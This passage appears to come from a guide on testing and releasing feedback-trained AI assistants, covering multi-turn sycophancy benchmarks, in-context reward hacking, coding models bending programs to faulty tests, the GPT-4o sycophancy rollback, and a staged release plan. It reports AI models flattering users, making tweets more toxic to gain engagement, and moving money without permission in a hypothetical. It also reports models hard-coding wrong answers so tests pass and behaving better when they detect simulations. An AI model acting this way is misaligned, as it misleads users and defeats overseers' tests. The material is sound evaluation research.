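In that example, the company could calculate the larger risk from the smaller one. That calculation doesn't work if early mistakes make later ones more likely. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models given incomplete requests made premature assumptions that compounded over later turns.

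Pressure from the user can build up too. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, repeating a request or pushing back in response to the assistant. They tested eight models, used another language model to judge the transcripts, and found that models could drift slowly into sycophancy. They designed the scenarios to apply pressure over time and favoured ones that a DeepSeek model had failed, so the results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns, with each new challenge based on the model's last answer.

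Single-turn tests work for some failures. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, and its sycophancy rates were broadly similar for single messages and longer conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 98 per cent of the time on single messages and 98 to 100 per cent in conversations, probably because the memory that triggers the failure is there from the first message. A company can therefore use cheap single-turn tests to reject bad versions, but a version that passes them may still fail over many rounds.

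### Reward hacking without training

In-context reward hacking occurs when repeated feedback leads a deployed model to optimize a proxy so far that it causes harm, with no change to the model's weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes two ways this can happen.

In output refinement, the model repeatedly revises its output based on how people react to it. In one experiment, a model rewrote tweets to increase engagement, as judged by simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes how it pursues a task after something blocks it. For example, an agent that can't pay an invoice because the account is short might take money from another account without permission. A test that stopped at the first tweet or error message would miss both problems.

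A different team, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), studied output refinement in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of a model rewrote each of 23 college application essays five times, while another scored each version and suggested changes. The researchers varied how much of the history each copy could see. They also hired 23 people to score the essays with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of rewrites.

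The scores GPT-3.5 gave rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. A third copy of the model, given one essay at a time without the history, produced scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as a judge. The gap between the judge and the humans was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge had different amounts of history. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem. Both models are now old, but a company that uses a model to score a finished letter should still give the judge only that letter and the facts, in a fresh context.

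Alexander Pan's team recommended testing with more rounds of feedback, more kinds of feedback loop and more unusual observations. For the weekly assistant, testers might add rounds by having it revise one letter fifty times, since the models in *BioBlue* often failed only after a period of competent play. In a different kind of loop, the assistant could keep editing until an employer's screening software accepts the letter. Unusual observations could include a CV that fails to load or screening software that rejects everything.

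### Coding models with faulty tests

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, tested models with unusual observations. A model wrote a program, received the result of one failed test, revised the program, and repeated this up to eight times. For each of 184 problems, the researchers swapped the correct answers of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. They measured success with a separate set of hidden, correct tests.

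The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct. The last two rows are for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model that the researchers had trained to revise code.

| Model | First program | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on correct tests | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
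| Qwen3 8B, also trained on faulty tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |

After one revision, GPT-5 had lost 13 per cent of its original score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12 per cent, so they would have looked about equally robust in a short test. After eight revisions, GPT-5 had lost 5 per cent and Claude 26 per cent. GPT-5 tended to follow the most recent feedback, so it often undid a bad change when it next saw a correct test. Claude more often added new errors to old ones. GPT-5's score was also higher after every even-numbered revision than after the odd-numbered ones on either side, so its result depended on when the test stopped.

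The researchers also counted the revisions in which a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test. Occasionally a model hard-coded the wrong answer; for example, one program began reporting that zero is prime. More often the model reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong answer seemed right, which is harder for a reviewer to notice.

Qwen3 8B made 229 such changes before training, 855 after training on correct tests, and 85 after training that also included faulty tests. Part of the rise may reflect better programming, because the counts include only programs that also passed all the correct tests the model could be shown. The models could revise only their code, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have told a user that a test was wrong.

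Training on faulty tests slightly lowered Qwen3 8B's final score on a separate benchmark with correct feedback, to 37.4 per cent instead of 38.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had become more cautious about accepting feedback. A company that trains its assistant to resist bad corrections should therefore check that it still accepts good ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a deployed loop of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

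OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

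Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 1.2 points in favour of the flattering reply. The honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher with any two of the changes, but 0.6 points lower with all three.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

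Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, give more detail from interviews for *The New York Times*. According to employees, users in the A/B tests preferred the chosen version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees' account suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning.

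The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery improves the measures OpenAI was using to test the update, so including more users in the A/B tests would not have solved this problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

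The restored version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update called GG, which OpenAI wanted to keep for its improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A company should choose the version it would restore, and test that version too, before it has to roll back an update.

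### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to have volunteers test some models before release. It had already said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

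For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. This is substantial progress, but the offline test used fixed messages and the A/B figures came from a random sample of replies, so neither measures how behaviour changes during a conversation. A developer that uses a sycophancy score as a reward also needs a different measure to check the result.

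Psychiatrists at Stanford worked with the non-profit Common Sense Media to compare the two models, and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, told the reporters that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over longer conversations. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and new tests that cover emotional reliance on the chatbot.

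The commercial pressure remained. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also brought GPT-4o back after some paying users objected to losing it. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). A company that withdraws a version that flatters people should expect similar objections from the users who liked it most.

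### A release procedure for the weekly assistant

The company can keep retraining the assistant every week but release a new model only once a month, which leaves time to observe outcomes. It can still adjust letter length weekly by changing an instruction. It also needs to keep one outcome out of training, in this case the share of users who, 30 days after sending a letter and knowing what came of it, say they would send the same letter again.

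| Stage | Who uses the new version | The company continues if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated users, for 50 turns per conversation and ten retrainings | Invented claims don't become more common over turns or retrainings |
| First release | 1,500 randomly chosen users, compared with 1,500 on the old version | The 30-day outcome is no more than 3 points lower |
| Wider release | A fifth of users | The same limit holds overall and for new, heavy and inexperienced users |
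| Full release | Everyone except a permanent comparison group | The gap from the comparison group stays within the limit |

The simulation has to include retraining, since a fault may appear only after several rounds of it. Simulated users should rate the letters, and the company should train a spare copy of the system on those ratings and repeat the process.

Suppose that in the first release, the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 70 to 78 per cent, but the 30-day outcome falls from 62 to 57 per cent. The number of users needed in each group to detect a change from p₁ to p₂, with 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance, is about

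n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives about 1,500 users in each group for the fall in the outcome and 470 for the rise in ratings. With 500 users in each group, the company would have an 82 per cent chance of detecting the improvement in ratings but a 36 per cent chance of detecting the harm. These figures count only users who answer the 30-day question, so if half of those invited reply, the company has to invite 3,000 users in each group to get 1,500 answers.

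The outcome has fallen by more than 3 points, so the company should restore the old version. The 8-point gain in ratings doesn't offset the 5-point loss, because higher ratings are only useful as a sign that the letters are helping people. The company should then find letters that users rated highly but later regretted sending, and correct the training signal. Otherwise the next version will probably learn the same behaviour.

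The company should set the limit before it sees any results, when nobody has a reason to defend the new version. With 1,500 users in each group and a 3-point limit, it would withdraw about 87 per cent of versions that truly lower the outcome by 5 points, and about 5 per cent of versions that don't change it. The company should also set the date of the check in advance, because if it tested for significance at five evenly spaced times, even a version that changed nothing would have about a 14 per cent chance of producing a "significant" difference at least once. Some events, such as a confirmed case of the assistant inventing a professional licence, should trigger a rollback without any statistics.

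The permanent comparison group should be a random sample of users who keep the same tested version for a year, and the company should leave their data out of training. Comparing them with other users reveals losses that build up over several releases. If each release lowers the outcome by half a point, the company would need about 148,000 users in each group to detect the loss from one release. After ten releases the total loss is 5 points, and 1,500 users in each group are enough to detect it. The comparison group's version is also a natural one to restore, because the company has observed it the longest.

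The company should use the 30-day outcome to reject versions, not to choose the best of many. If it tested 20 equally good versions on 1,500 users each and kept the highest scorer, chance alone would make that version look about 2.3 points better than it was. Repeating this selection over many rounds would turn the outcome into another training signal.

### Warning signs

Many of the faults in earlier sections produce recognisable patterns in the company's data.

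| Warning sign | Likely fault | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while the 30-day outcome falls | Over-optimisation of the ratings | Whether an earlier version from the same training run does better |
| The reward model's score rises, but fresh human judgements don't improve | The learner is exploiting the reward model's errors | The highest-scoring letters, read by people with the facts |
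| Letters swing between too long and too short | Corrections are too strong for the age of the evidence | Whether smaller corrections reduce the swings |
| Requests rise only among users who receive reminders | The learner is influencing the behaviour it predicts | What happens when randomly chosen users get fewer reminders |
| Replies get worse as conversations get longer | In-context reward hacking, or the model copying its own earlier replies | The same request in a fresh context |
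| Averages hold steady, but serious complaints come from a few similar users | The learner treats vulnerable users differently | Replies to identical requests from users with different histories |
| Regular users like a style that newcomers dislike | The learner has changed users' tastes | New users randomly assigned to start later |
| Letters written with help improve while unaided writing declines | Dependence | How much of each draft the assistant writes |
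| A correction fixes one phrase and a synonym replaces it | The learner has adapted to the rule, not the reason for it | Similar cases that the correction didn't mention |
| Flattery falls, but users find replies cold | Overcorrection | Whether replies acknowledge what users said about their situation |

Pulipaka and colleagues saw the last pattern in their tests. When they told models to put accuracy first, the models became cold and paternalistic. A test that measured only sycophancy would have counted this as an improvement, so they scored emotional support separately.

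Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. For example, letters may get worse in long conversations simply because users with difficult requests talk for longer. The company should therefore repeat the request in a fresh context before it changes the assistant.

### Harms that a comparison misses

Comparing two groups of users can't reveal a harm that affects both equally. Suppose the new version's exaggerations make employers distrust all cover letters, and the share of letters that lead to an interview falls from 10 to 8 per cent in both groups. The comparison would show no difference. The company could release the new version in only some cities, but a few dozen cities provide much weaker evidence than thousands of users, and many people apply for jobs in other cities, so the company would still need the panel of employers.

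Severe harm to a small group is also easy to miss. If the new version cuts the outcome from 62 to 12 per cent for 2 per cent of users and affects no one else, the average falls by 1 point. Detecting that drop would take about 37,000 users on each version. A far smaller test would be enough if the company knew which users to examine, but it may not know until some of them complain.

A version can still be harmful even if a test finds no significant difference. If 1,500 users in each group give identical results, the 95 per cent confidence interval still includes a fall of about 3.5 points. A 30-day measure also can't show what happens to someone's writing over two years, and a larger sample won't reveal harms that nobody measured.

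Simulations can also mislead if the assistant can tell that the users aren't real, because it may behave better with them than with paying customers. The company can make simulations harder to recognise by building them from real requests, with users' permission, and can check for differences by comparing the assistant's behaviour in them with its behaviour after release. Even if the behaviour matches, the assistant may not have met a situation in which it would act differently.
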